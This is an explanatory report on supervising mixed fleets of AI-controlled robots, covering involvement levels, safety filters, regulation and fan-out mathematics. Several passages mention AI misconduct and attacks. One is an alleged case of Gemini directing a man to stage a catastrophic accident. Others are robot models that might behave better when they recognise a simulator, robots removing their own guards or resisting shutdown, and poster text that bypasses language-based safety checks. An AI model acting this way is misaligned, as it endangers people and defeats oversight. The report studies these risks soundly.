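# Supervising and Coordinating Many Different AI-Controlled Robots

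## Physical AI agents and the task of supervising them

A physical AI agent is an AI system that senses the world, chooses actions toward a goal and carries them out through a machine, such as a car, a drone, a warehouse cart, a robot arm or a humanoid. Writers call the field "physical AI" or "embodied AI". *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) places it where two older technologies overlap: classical robots, which have bodies but little autonomy, and software agents, which have some autonomy but no body. The paper acknowledges that "embodied AI" is partly a marketing term and that the field grew out of ordinary robotics. Still, recent language and image models have widened what a robot's software can decide. A newer robot may take an instruction in plain words and work out the motions itself, rather than repeat a programmed motion as older machines do.

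Many robots are not physical AI agents. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) uses the International Organization for Standardization's definition of an industrial robot, an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". This definition doesn't require a camera or a goal, so an arm that repeats one weld all day is an industrial robot but not a physical AI agent. The World Economic Forum (2025) expects manufacturers to keep using a mix of rules-based robots, trained robots, and robots that take in their context and plan, depending on what each production line needs.

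### The loop of sensing, deciding and acting

A knee-high delivery robot carrying groceries might arrive at the kerb of a side street. Its cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) capture the scene many times a second. Software uses this data to estimate, for example, that the kerb drops nine centimetres, a van is approaching from thirty metres away, and a pedestrian is standing to the left. A planning program then compares possible ways to reach a doorstep across the street. The robot could wait, cross here, or use a ramp twenty metres along. The program picks the ramp, and a lower-level controller converts that choice into wheel speeds. As the robot moves, its sensors capture the scene from a slightly different place, and the process repeats.

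Because each action changes what the sensors pick up next, small errors can compound. If the height estimate is a few centimetres out, a wheel goes over the edge. The software must then choose its next move from a tilted position that its training may never have covered, while the van is still approaching.

Stopping a robot helps only in some places. A safe state is a condition a machine can enter and stay in without harming anyone. The delivery robot is in a safe state when it stands still on the pavement, but not when it stands still halfway across the road. A designer may also add a safety filter, which checks each command just before the robot executes it and alters any command that would lead to danger, for instance by cutting the wheel speed near an edge.

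In some robots, the deciding part of the loop is a chain of separate programs. In others, it is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in words into motor commands. Still others use an embodied reasoning model, a vision-language model that plans the robot's steps and calls other programs to carry them out.

### How much a person does

People can enter this loop at different points. The table follows the same robot at the same kerb.

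| Level of involvement | Who controls movement | What the person does | If the connection drops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teleoperation | A person at a distance | Watches the video and steers the robot down the ramp | Nobody is driving, and the robot has to reach a safe state alone |
| Remote assistance | The robot's own software | Answers a question, such as whether to go round some roadworks | The robot waits for an answer or falls back on a cautious default |
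| Supervision of goals | The robot's own software | Sets the deliveries and the forbidden streets, and watches for alarms | The robot carries on with its last instructions |
| None | The robot's own software | Nothing | Nothing changes |

Teleoperation and remote assistance both put a person in front of a screen, but they require different amounts of attention. A teleoperator cannot look away while the robot is moving. A remote assistant can serve several robots, provided that they do not all need help at once. A robot may also pass through three of these levels in a single trip, so the label describes how the robot is operating at a given moment more than the robot itself.

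The car industry's scale instead measures what a person inside the car must be ready to do. The International Energy Agency (IEA) describes the levels in *Autonomous vehicles* (2026). At Level 2, the car handles steering and speed, but the driver must be able to take full control instantly. At Level 3, the driver may look away from the road but must take over when warned; the first such system, from Mercedes-Benz, gave the driver ten seconds to do so. Level 4 covers driverless taxis ("robotaxis") that work only within a set area, such as one city. Level 5, a car that drives itself without such limits, is not expected in the foreseeable future.

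Mercedes-Benz dropped its Level 3 system from its latest model update in early 2026, and the IEA sees a wider industry shift back toward more capable Level 2 systems. It cites the cost of redundant hardware and rules that differ by country, and notes that Level 4 avoids the mid-drive handover and the legal uncertainty around it.

A Level 4 taxi has no driver, but its level doesn't specify how many people support it. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) describes a George Washington University study of the whole work system of taxi automation, which found that automation regroups the work. Robotaxi fleets can still require remote assistance, people who go out to stranded cars, maintenance, cleaning and customer support. Similarly, most current uses of humanoids are specialised and often need teleoperation, according to *Global Sales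 of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (International Federation of Robotics, 2026). A video of a humanoid folding towels is therefore not enough to determine which row of the table it belongs in.

### Kinds of difference within a fleet

A fleet is a group of many physical agents run by one organisation, whether or not they share a task. The members of a heterogeneous fleet differ in body, software, task or way of failing, and may also have different owners.

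A hospital might run forty delivery carts, six robot arms in its pharmacy and laboratory, and a few drones that carry blood samples to a clinic across the river. Each type comes from a different maker. If a supervisor presses "stop", the three types respond differently because their bodies differ. The carts stand still, which is harmless unless they block a bed. The arms freeze, perhaps while holding a glass vial. Drones in flight have to hover, which drains their batteries, or find somewhere to land.

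Differences in software version are harder to spot. Suppose twenty of the carts received an update on Tuesday and the other twenty have not. All forty look identical, but they may behave differently at a lift door, so a nurse who has learned to predict one cart may be wrong about another.

Ownership also affects who may install an update, who can read the logs and who may order a shutdown. The hospital might have bought the carts, leased the arms and rented the drones from a company that keeps control of their software. According to the International Federation of Robotics, renting out robots as a service is already the dominant business model for professional service robots in the United States.

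Tasks differ in what they can tolerate. A ten-minute delay is acceptable for clean linen but not for blood needed in an operating theatre, so the two call for different responses. The machines also fail in different ways, some much easier to notice than others. A cart that loses track of its position stops and blocks the corridor, and somebody complains within a minute. An arm that misreads a label puts the wrong drug in a tray and keeps working without triggering an alarm.

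This variety will probably last. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, notes that each robotics company is pursuing its own approach and that parts are still largely non-standardised. CSET is concerned with manufacturing cost, but for the hospital, the lack of standards may also mean three control screens and three different sets of alarms.

A fleet of robots is a team only if its members share a task and depend on one another. Two robotaxis in the same fleet carry different passengers, so if one breaks down, the other can usually continue. In a team, a cart might bring samples to a robotic arm, which packs them into a box for a drone to fly away. If the arm jams, the cart and the drone soon have nothing useful to do.

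A swarm is a group of machines, usually many and similar, in which each follows local rules about its neighbours, such as keeping two metres apart and matching their heading. No central plan assigns each machine its place, so a supervisor steers the whole swarm by changing its rules or boundary. The swarm may behave in ways that surprise the people who wrote the rules. For example, Perlo and colleagues imagine a physically jammed swarm whose machines run people over while trying to free themselves.

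### How many there are

According to the International Federation of Robotics in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), there were 5 million industrial robots worldwide in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier and more than twice as many as seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China, and the federation forecasts 655,000 installations for 2026. As the definition above implies, the count covers programmable arms and similar machines, and it does not show how many choose their own actions.

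Robotaxis fit the definition of a physical AI agent much better, and there are far fewer of them. The IEA counts 8,000 in around 20 cities, more than double the number a year earlier. It cites estimates for 2035 ranging from 700,000 to 3 million, so the pace of growth is very uncertain.

Humanoid robots are as rare as robotaxis. The International Federation of Robotics reports that suppliers sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025, out of almost 250,000 professional service robots. These figures cover one year of sales by a sample of 238 suppliers, so they can't be added to the stock of factory robots. CSET sees an "enormous" gap between impressive demonstrations and millions of affordable robots acting independently.

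### Three claims about catastrophe

Accident investigators and courts know roughly what to do when one robot injures one person. The worry about catastrophe depends on three further claims and is persuasive mainly when they are taken together.

A robot body can let an AI system act without human help. An AI system without a body has to persuade, pay or trick a person before it can move anything in the physical world, and people can refuse or lose interest. *The Case for Physical AI Safety (2026)*, a white paper from a new nonprofit called the Physical AI Safety Institute, illustrates this "human bottleneck" with a case now in litigation. Google's Gemini allegedly sent a man to a storage unit at Miami International Airport to stage a "catastrophic accident" involving a truck. He gave up waiting for the truck and went home. If the same software had controlled a capable robot, it might not have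 needed him. The white paper acknowledges that frontier AI systems would currently find it easier to get people to act than to control a robot to the same end, but predicts that this will change.

Another version of the claim concerns dependence. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* points out that an AI system that harmed the people who maintain its hardware would undermine its own survival. Robots good enough to do that maintenance would remove this restraint. Human rulers and owners also depend on other people's labour, and Perlo and colleagues warn that robots could make employers less responsive to workers and might even facilitate a coup. The evidence on the claim consists of arguments about what embodiment adds, trials of what robots can physically do, and tests of whether their software recognises and refuses dangerous instructions.

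A company can double its robots with a purchase order, but the person supervising them has no more attention to give. The supervision ratio is the number of machines in service per human supervisor on duty, and commercial pressure pushes it upward. Salvador notes that much of the potential labour saving in robotaxis arises because one employee may support several vehicles. A related term, fan-out, is the number of robots one person can supervise before adding another robot brings no gain.

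In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, written for RAND, an American policy research organisation, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) make the same point about a whole country. They warn that robots will leave the officials who oversee them "vastly outnumbered". Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson suggest that giving an AI system a physical body could also make it much harder to undo its actions, confine it for testing or shut it off. Mathematical models of attention, experiments in which people supervise many robots, and staffing records from working fleets all bear on this claim.

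The remaining claim is that shared software makes machines fail together. Safety engineers use the term "common-cause failure" for one event or flaw that makes many machines fail at once. The IEA describes robotaxis as centralised fleets that operators improve through software updates. A faulty update could therefore reach every car. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use "monoculture" for a world in which one or a few AI models dominate and their subtle flaws turn up everywhere. Vermeer and colleagues add that an attacker might exploit a weakness common to many robots and issue malicious instructions to all of them. They also think existing security practice for such machines could mitigate the risks if companies applied it properly. The evidence for shared failures comes from incident reports, including mass stoppages of driverless cars, and from scenarios that extend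 those incidents to larger and more capable fleets.

The second and third claims lead to different choices about which robots to buy. If the hospital bought everything from one maker, its supervisors would have a single screen and a single set of alarms, but every machine would be exposed to the same bad update. Buying from three makers spreads that risk but makes the supervisors' job harder. It may also spread the risk less than it appears to, because a cart, an arm and a drone from three different makers could all be running on the same underlying AI model.

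## What changes when an AI system acts through a body

People who run AI software usually contain its mistakes by testing it on a copy of the real system, requiring approval before consequential actions, pausing it when something looks wrong, and restoring a backup if damage is done. These methods rely on properties of computer systems. For example, a copied database behaves like the original, and a backup contains every byte of the earlier state. A robot acting on the physical world lacks these properties, and engineers have only partial substitutes.

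| Safeguard | For software | For a physical agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trial copy | Testers run the program on an exact copy of the data | Testers run it in a simulator that approximates friction, light and people |
| Approval before action | The action waits until somebody answers | Traffic, falling objects and pedestrians keep moving |
| Pause | The program halts and little else changes | Halting may drop a load or block a road |
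| Undo | The operator restores a backup | Somebody repairs, replaces or compensates |
| Record | The log shows which commands ran | The log shows what the machine estimated and did |

Software and robots differ here only in degree. Sending an email can't be undone, and a test on a copied database leaves out the customers who will use the real one. But a software operator can usually require a check before the few irreversible steps, while the rest of the system waits. This is harder with a car or a robot arm, because almost every movement is irreversible.

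### Rehearsal in simulation

A robot simulator computes how bodies move, how surfaces grip and how a scene looks to a camera. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (Kojima, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a place to train and test robots, where they can fail many times without hurting anyone. But a model that behaves well in simulation may behave differently on real hardware, a problem called the "reality gap." Perlo and colleagues call this gap a persistent problem and a source of accidental harm.

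Suppose a simulator gives a hospital floor a friction coefficient of 0.6, so a cart moving at 2 m/s can stop in about 0.34 m. If somebody has just mopped the floor and the real coefficient is 0.3, the cart needs 0.68 m and hits a patient standing half a metre away. Many testers randomise their simulated scenes, and they can include friction, but they can only vary the conditions they thought of.

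Language models sometimes recognise that they are being evaluated. Alt and colleagues worry that capable future robot models might likewise learn to recognise a simulator and behave better there than elsewhere. This is one reason the researchers want to test on real robots from the start. But real tests are slow and expensive, and nobody can ethically stage the most dangerous situations, such as a toddler wandering behind a reversing forklift. Testers therefore rely on simulation most for the accidents where they have the least real data to check the simulator against.

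### How long the world waits

Requiring approval before action works only if the action can wait until the answer arrives. A car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and braking at 6 m/s² needs v²/(2a) = 225/12 = 18.75 m to stop, where v is its speed and a its braking deceleration. Each 0.1 s of delay before the brakes engage adds 1.5 m. The delays below are illustrative round numbers.

| Who decides to brake | Delay | Distance before braking | Total stopping distance |
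| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software in the car | 0.2 s | 3 m | about 22 m |
| Driver in the car | 1.5 s | 22.5 m | about 41 m |
| Distant person already watching | 3 s | 45 m | about 64 m |
| Distant person who must first understand the scene | 10 s | 150 m | about 169 m |

The same arithmetic gives the time available for a decision. If an obstacle comes into view at distance d, the car has (d − v²/(2a))/v seconds before it must brake fully. At 40 m that is 1.4 seconds, which has to cover noticing the obstacle, sending the video, waiting for a person's judgement and receiving the reply. Even at 100 m it is only 5.4 seconds.

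Slowing down allows much more time for a decision. At 5 m/s the braking distance falls to about 2 m, which leaves 7.6 seconds before the car must brake for the obstacle at 40 m. A stationary car has no deadline from its own motion. This is why remote assistance can work. The car stops in front of the roadworks and then requests help, and the decision is no longer urgent as long as the car can safely stay where it is.

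A remote operator can choose destinations, close a street to the whole fleet, decide whether a stopped car may cross a solid line to pass a parked lorry, or tell a robot to stay put until a technician comes. She can't decide whether to brake for a child. In general, she can make a decision only if her answer will arrive while the machine can still reach a safe state. Direct teleoperation can meet this condition at low speed. With a 0.3 s delay, a delivery robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 45 cm before it responds to the operator, which is tolerable on an empty pavement.

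The deadline also applies to software supervisors. If a second AI model takes two seconds to read and approve each plan, the car travels 30 m in that time. Alt and colleagues argue that monitoring methods must become much more efficient before anyone can use them inside fast control loops.

### When stopping adds danger

Kojima and colleagues write that pressing the emergency stop solves the problem inside a fenced factory cell. In a home or a café it often doesn't, because people are within reach and somebody still has to deal with whatever the robot was doing. For example, a kitchen robot that cuts power to its motors while carrying a pan of boiling water may drop the pan.

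Machine designers have long known this, and the law reflects it. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires most machines to have an emergency stop but exempts those whose risk it would not reduce. The stop must not create additional risks, and where necessary it must trigger protective movements. Designers must also pay particular attention to keeping whatever the machine is holding from falling if the power or network connection fails. One way to do this is to use a gripper that locks shut when it loses power. For drones, Perlo and colleagues note that the UK requires a way to return safely to the ground after a system failure or a lost connection.

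Stopping in the open therefore requires some planning. The machine has to work out which safe state it can still reach, given where it is and what it is carrying, possibly just after something has broken. A car whose front camera has failed, for example, has to find the roadside without it.

Groups of machines complicate this further. The Machinery Regulation requires machines designed to work together to have stop controls that can also halt related equipment if its continued operation may be dangerous. This may do little for the hospital's chain of cart, arm and drone, because the three makers may never have designed their products to work together, and the regulation excludes aircraft.

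Pausing a whole fleet is also slower than pausing a program. Alt and colleagues point out that shutting down or reconfiguring robots may require people to visit many warehouses, hospitals and homes. A permanent network connection would avoid the visits, but it would also give attackers a way in and raise privacy concerns.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Resisting failure and recovering from it are different abilities, and the difference matters more for robots because their actions are typically irreversible. In *From bits to atoms*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore treat recoverability as a separate part of safety. They would measure it by introducing faults and recording how often the robot's fallback routines succeed and how long they take. A cart that has spilled a bag of infusion fluid cannot undo the spill, but it can stop spreading the fluid, warn people away and call a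 cleaner.

Operators can still roll back a robot's software. The hospital can reinstall last week's version on all forty carts in an evening, which prevents the next accident but doesn't repair damage already done.

Some harm also occurs well after the movement that caused it. Alt and colleagues give the example of a robot handing a knife to a toddler. The robot may move slowly and gently throughout, and may be on the other side of the room when the child gets cut. They also imagine an automated laboratory that makes and releases a hazardous compound.

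Irreversible harm is a reason for alarm only when it is also severe. Breaking a plate is irreversible, but its owner can buy another. The concern about irreversibility therefore applies much more strongly to a self-driving car than to a robot that folds towels.

### Acting on an estimate

The braking calculation used three numbers that the car had to infer. It measures its speed, estimates the distance to the obstacle from sensor data, and assumes how well the tyres grip. Feng and colleagues describe how an attacker can use a laser to disrupt a lidar's detection of obstacles, and they note that an unlucky reflection can cause the same failure without an attacker. When detection fails in this way, a checker that reads the car's plan in words will find nothing wrong with a plan such as "continue to the next junction".

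A camera-based model can also misread a scene in ways that an ordinary sensor cannot. Alt and colleagues cite real-world trials in which text on posters and bags caused robots to bypass language-based safety checks, under varied lighting and from different angles. The cameras worked correctly, but the model treated the text as an instruction.

Logs have the same limitation. An investigator who finds the entry "no pedestrian ahead" learns what the software concluded, but may be unable to find out whether anyone was there unless the operator also kept the raw sensor data.

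### Safety filters and control barrier functions

A distant person is too slow to make urgent decisions, so a system on board the robot has to make them. One approach is to let an AI model do the planning and put a safety filter between the model and the motors. The filter can be as simple as a speed limit or a virtual fence. Control barrier functions are a way to build a filter that comes with a mathematical proof.

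The engineer begins with a function h(x) of the state x, meaning the condition of the machine and its surroundings. The function must be zero or positive in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. For the car, the state consists of the distance d to a stationary obstacle and the speed v, and a suitable function is

h = d − v²/(2a)

where a is now the hardest braking the car can manage. This is the distance that would be left over if the car braked fully from this moment on. At 15 m/s with the obstacle 40 m away, h is 21.25 m. When h reaches zero, the car can only just stop in time.

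The filter then allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is a function that equals zero at h = 0 and increases with h. The condition limits how fast the car may use up its margin. Far from the obstacle, h is large and may fall quickly. At h = 0 the right-hand side is zero, so h may not fall any further. A car that starts with h ≥ 0 and always obeys the condition therefore never enters the unsafe region. With the simple choice α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive constant, the margin after t seconds is at least h(0)e^(−γt), which shrinks towards zero without crossing it.

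To turn this into a rule for the pedals, let u be the commanded acceleration, with −a as full braking. The distance d shrinks at rate v, so

dh/dt = −v − (v/a)u

Substituting this into the condition and solving for u gives

u ≤ −a + aγh/v

The table uses γ = 1 per second and assumes in each row that the car is travelling at 15 m/s.

| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | Largest permitted acceleration |
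| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 m | 41.25 m | +10.5 m/s², more than an ordinary car can produce |
| 40 m | 21.25 m | +2.5 m/s² |
| 30 m | 11.25 m | −1.5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 1.25 m | −5.5 m/s² |
| 18.75 m | 0 m | −6 m/s² |

At 60 m the filter allows any command. At 30 m it requires gentle braking, and by 18.75 m it requires full braking. The filter picks the permitted command closest to the one the planner requested. Much of the method's appeal for AI-controlled robots is that the proof doesn't depend on how the planner works, so it covers both a hand-written program and a VLA whose workings nobody understands.

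The proof holds only if several assumptions are true, the most obvious being that perception is correct. If the sensors place the obstacle 18.75 m away when it is really 15.75 m away, the filter applies full braking at once, but the car still hits the obstacle at 6 m/s. The filter's model of how the car responds must also be accurate. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², a car that begins braking 18.75 m from the obstacle hits it at 8.7 m/s.

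The guarantee also requires a safe starting point. When a child steps out from behind a van 10 m ahead, h is suddenly −8.75 m, and no command can prevent the collision, though full braking makes it less severe. There may also be no safe command when there are several dangers at once. For example, avoiding an obstacle ahead may require hard braking, while avoiding a collision with a lorry following too closely may require gentle braking.

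Engineers deal with some of this by adding a buffer. An allowance of 3 m for sensor error and 0.3 s for delay raises the distance at which the car must brake fully from 18.75 m to 26.25 m. With a buffer, the machine operates more cautiously and does less work in a day, so a fleet operator has a commercial reason to keep the buffer small.

### Dangers without a formula

A household robot tidying a kitchen might set a soft toy on a hot stove, where it catches fire. The robot can do this without breaking any limit on speed, force or distance, because its arm moves slowly, releases the toy gently and stays clear of the walls.

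An engineer who foresaw this accident could write a barrier function to prevent it, such as one that keeps the toy at least 30 cm from any hotplate above 60 °C. Plastic lids and tea towels would need similar rules, with an exception for saucepans, which belong on the stove, and the list would never be complete. Each rule also needs a component that recognises objects such as the toy or the hotplate, and that component will probably be a neural network. The proof assumes that this component's outputs are correct, so most of the uncertainty is now in a part of the system that the proof doesn't cover.

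Alt and colleagues observe that safety for self-driving cars centres on avoiding collisions, whereas most physical tasks require contact. For such tasks, designers can limit a robot's force instead of forbidding contact. According to Feng and colleagues, the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 for collaborative robots lists how much force, pressure and energy parts of the human body can take. Such limits work well for an accidental bump, but a force that is harmless from a padded gripper can cause a serious wound if the gripper is holding a knife.

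Text filters have the opposite weakness. Feng and colleagues note that they cannot verify whether a movement is physically safe, and that an instruction with no harmful words may still lead to a dangerous action. They recommend checking plans against physical constraints while keeping the existing checks on meaning and context. This is sensible, but those existing checks still depend on a model's judgement, which has to be tested rather than proved correct.

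### What standards and laws cover

Collisions are only one corner of what can go wrong. Perlo and colleagues divide the risks of embodied AI into four groups:

- Physical risks include deliberate attacks and accidents.
- Informational risks include the loss of privacy when a robot carries cameras through a home, and false statements that people trust because a helpful machine made them.
- Economic risks include lost jobs, wider inequality and the concentration of power in the hands of whoever owns the robots.
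- Social risks include discrimination, unclear liability, opaque decisions, unhealthy attachment to machines, and larger changes in how people live.

They then compared these risks with policies in the United States, the European Union and the UK for ordinary robots, self-driving cars and AI agents without bodies. The policies covered physical and informational risks the most. They found a significant lack of governance for every economic risk across all three technologies. Some existing rights are also hard to apply to robots. For instance, European data protection law lets a person appeal to a human about certain automated decisions, but it's unclear how anyone would do so during a physical encounter with a robot.

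Technical standards focus on physical accidents. The main standard for factory robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in February 2025 (ISO, 2025). The new edition of its first part adds cybersecurity requirements, sorts robots into two classes and includes safety requirements for robots that work close to people. It applies to workplaces closed to the public, where the operators are working adults. Its published scope excludes service robots, consumer products, healthcare robots, airborne robots, and military and police uses (ISO, 2025).

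The standard's table of contents doesn't mention AI or machine learning, but its limits on force and requirements for stopping apply whatever software controls the robot, including a learned controller. Feng and colleagues describe the engineering tradition behind the standard as aiming to prevent harm from random hardware failures and systematic software faults. But a VLA can put a toy on a stove even when every component works as built. ISO also says that only a specific application can be validated as collaborative, not the robot by itself. That rule suits an arm that does one job, but a robot that takes spoken instructions may change applications several times an hour.

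Service robots have their own standard, ISO 13482. Perlo and colleagues cite a 2025 edition, but ISO lists the second edition, which will replace the 2014 one, as a final draft awaiting approval. The draft covers personal and commercial service robots, sets conditions for physical contact with people, and excludes industrial and medical uses. The hospital would therefore need to consult one standard for its corridor carts, possibly another for the arms in its closed pharmacy, and aviation rules for its drones.

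The Machinery Regulation addresses learning more directly. It requires machines whose control systems have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" to stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Manufacturers must also make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess safety components whose self-evolving behaviour comes from machine learning. CEMA's *The new Machinery Regulation is published* describes a supervisory function for autonomous mobile machines that alerts a person and lets them stop the machine, restart it or send it to a safe position.

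Several of these terms remain vague. "Self-evolving" clearly fits a controller that keeps learning while in use, but it's less clear whether it fits a network trained once and then frozen. Perlo and colleagues ask whether correcting a machine "at all times" means intervening in its movements as they happen or sending it an update later. At 15 m/s, only an onboard system could intervene in movements as they happen. Perlo and colleagues also doubt that the laboratories that now test locks and materials can evaluate the behaviour of an AI-controlled robot.

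A correction to the published text changed the date from which the Machinery Regulation applies to 20 January 2027, as IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* records. Until then, the Machinery Directive of 2006 remains in place. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, stopped most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems from applying directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

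*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the decision concerning, because AI now performs safety-critical functions once left to mechanical guards or human judgement. Both could be right, depending on requirements that the Commission has yet to adopt. For up to eighteen months after January 2027, learned controllers in machines may be covered by the clauses on self-evolving behaviour but not by the more detailed AI requirements. The Machinery Regulation excludes motor vehicles, so it does not cover robotaxis.

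### How a body limits harm

Bodies also restrain AI systems. A program can copy itself to another continent in seconds, while a cart moving at 2 m/s needs more than eight minutes to travel a kilometre. People can see the cart coming, shut a door in front of it or pick it up. It also needs electricity and spare parts, so an owner can soon bring a fleet to a halt by not charging it, whatever commands the software sends.

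Some physical limits are also more dependable than a safety filter because they require no perception. Kojima and colleagues describe soft materials, spring-loaded joints that absorb shocks, and limits on motor torque. An arm with motors too weak to break a bone by pressing cannot do so even if its model mistakes a wrist for a cable. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes a test for the maximum force that robots in its first class can exert.

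The reply is weaker for machines that need strength or speed. A robot that lifts patients must be strong enough to injure one. A 50 kg delivery robot moving at 1.5 m/s carries about 56 joules of kinetic energy, while a two-tonne car at 15 m/s carries 225,000, about 4,000 times as much. Harm from one machine usually stays local, but a fault in shared software can affect many machines at once. Alt and colleagues add that a sufficiently dexterous robot might remove its own guards, which would turn a physical safeguard into something the software can alter. The difference in energy matters even for robots that can't do this. A slow, light cart can operate safely with a crude filter and a person who takes ten seconds to answer, but a car in traffic can't.

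## How many robots one person can supervise: the mathematics

A supervisor who takes ten seconds to help one cart will take longer if three other carts need help at the same time. The number of robots she can supervise depends on how often each one needs help, how long each response takes, and whether requests arrive close together. Fan-out formulas cover the first two factors for a single supervisor. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, covers clustered requests and groups of supervisors.

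### Fan-out for identical robots

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, a 2004 paper, start from activity time (AT), the time a robot works effectively after each command. They divide it by interaction time (IT), the time a person spends on the robot for each command:

FO = AT/IT

A driver steers almost the whole time a car is moving, so AT is barely longer than IT and one person can drive only one car. A factory robot may stand idle during a day of set-up and then run for months, so its fan-out is very high.

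Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, use neglect time (NT) instead. This is how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. During that time she can help NT/IT other robots. Adding the robot she left gives

FO = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a delivery robot works acceptably for ten minutes unattended and then needs two minutes of help. The formula gives 10/2 + 1 = 6 robots. The supervisor helps robot A from minute 0 to minute 2, B from 2 to 4, and so on until she finishes with F at minute 12. A's ten minutes run out then, so she returns to A. With a seventh robot, A would be idle for two minutes in every round.

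The two formulas are consistent. Olsen and Wood write AT = O × IT + NT, where O is the share of the interaction during which the robot keeps working. If the robot works throughout, O is 1, AT is 12 minutes and both formulas give 6. If the robot stands still while the operator helps it, O is 0 and Olsen and Wood's ratio gives 5, because it counts only the robots working at any moment and leaves out the one she is helping.

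Neglect time depends on the robot, its surroundings and the chosen performance threshold. In simulated mazes, Crandall and colleagues found that a robot following a list of waypoints was still expected to perform at about 40% of capacity after 30 seconds of neglect. A robot that took one instruction per junction had dropped to zero or close to it. A company that sets a low threshold, accepting slow, hesitant robots, can therefore report a higher fan-out than one that demands brisk performance from the same machines.

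Interaction time isn't constant either. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to help, recalling that robot's situation, solving its problem and entering the command. They expect the first two to take longer as the team grows. Suppose an interaction takes two minutes with six robots, and each additional robot adds six seconds to every interaction. Doubling neglect time to twenty minutes then raises fan-out from 6 to about 9.5, whereas the simple formula gives 11.

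Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fan-Out Revisited* that neglect time mixes up how long a robot can work alone with how long the supervisor thinks it can. If she distrusts the delivery robot and checks it after four minutes instead of ten, she has time for only two others, so her fan-out is 3. If she trusts it to work alone for twenty minutes, it stands idle for ten of them. In their study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated fan-out.

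### Waiting and switching

The timetable for six robots works only if each robot needs help exactly when the supervisor becomes free. In practice requests overlap. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore add a wait time (WT):

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

Wait time (WT) includes the time a robot queues while the supervisor helps another robot, and the time before she notices that it needs help. Interaction time (IT) includes switching time, which she spends working out where the robot is and what it was doing. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure switching time separately because mouse clicks don't show when the supervisor has worked this out.

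The table applies this to the delivery robots, with illustrative values for switching and waiting.

| Times included | Calculation | Fan-out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two minutes of help | 10/2 + 1 | 6 |
| Half a minute of switching as well | 10/2.5 + 1 | 5 |
| A minute and a half of waiting as well | 10/4 + 1 | 3.5 |

So the supervisor can handle three robots, half of what the simple formula suggests. Cummings and Mitchell found similar drops when twelve people each supervised four simulated drones. Including waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. Most of the waiting came from problems the supervisor had not noticed. Those waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queueing. Only three people used each version of the software, so the percentages are rough.

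The formula probably shouldn't be taken too literally, because it treats a robot's waiting as if it used up the supervisor's time. That is fair when she has missed a problem, but while a robot queues, she is busy helping another one. Cummings and Mitchell offer the formula as a conservative upper limit, not an exact prediction. The formula is also circular, since the wait depends on the number of robots, which the formula is supposed to calculate. A queueing model avoids this by starting with the number of robots and working out the wait.

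### One supervisor with unlike robots

Suppose a hospital supervisor looks after a drone, a pharmacy arm and some carts. The drone can go four minutes unattended and then needs one minute of help. The arm can go ten minutes and then needs two, and each cart can go twenty and then needs one. If she supervised only one type of robot, she could handle five drones, six arms or 21 carts.

For mixed teams, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to attend to the rest. For robot i, this means

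NTᵢ ≥ sum of ITⱼ over every other robot j

The drone can be left alone for four minutes, just long enough for the supervisor to attend to one arm (two minutes) and two carts (one minute each). A third cart would raise that total to five minutes, and the team would fail the test. The drone has the shortest neglect time, so it limits how many carts she can add, even though carts are the easiest machines to supervise.

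The test is stricter than it needs to be. Each robot takes IT/(NT + IT) of her time. Olsen and Goodrich call this share robot attention demand in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. For the drone, the arm and three carts, the shares add up to 1/5 + 2/12 + 3/21, or about 51%. She could manage this team by returning to the drone between other jobs. The team fails the test only because the test allows for the case where all the other robots need help before she gets back to the drone.

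### Ten operators and 400 robots

The robots in a large fleet can share a group of operators. In a hypothetical fleet, 400 robots each ask for help once every two hours, a request takes two minutes on average, and ten operators are on duty.

The robots make 200 requests an hour, which take 400 minutes of work, and the operators have 600 minutes available. Each operator is busy 67% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time, so this group is close to that level.

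Fan-out for one operator is 120/2 + 1 = 61, so ten operators could supervise 610 robots only if they had no idle time and every request arrived exactly as one of them became free. When requests arrive at random, engineers often use the M/M/c model. It assumes a steady average rate of independent requests, service times that vary randomly following an exponential distribution, and a single first-come, first-served line. *Identifying Critical Fleet Sizes Using a Novel Agent-Based Modelling Framework* (2020) applies the model to driverless taxis, with passengers in the queue and vehicles as the servers.

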